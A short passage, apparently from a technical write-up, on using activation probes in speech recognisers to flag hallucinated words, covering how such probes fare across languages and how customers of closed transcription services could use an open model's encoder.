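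Language is a larger gap, because the earnings calls are all in English. The Mandarin results show that a correction tuned on English can ruin transcripts in another language without any sign of it in English tests. A monitor that only reads activations doesn't change the transcript, but its false alarm rate could change just as much in another language.

A customer of a closed service can't run these probes on the service's model, because the service returns only text and perhaps a few probabilities. The customer can instead run a small open model on the same audio and probe its encoder, since whether a recording contains speech doesn't depend on the recogniser. Żuławski's results suggest that even an early layer might be enough. However, this probe would only act as another voice activity detector, so it could not reveal a word that the closed model had added to real speech. To detect added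 words, the provider would have to run the probe on its own model and return the score with each segment.
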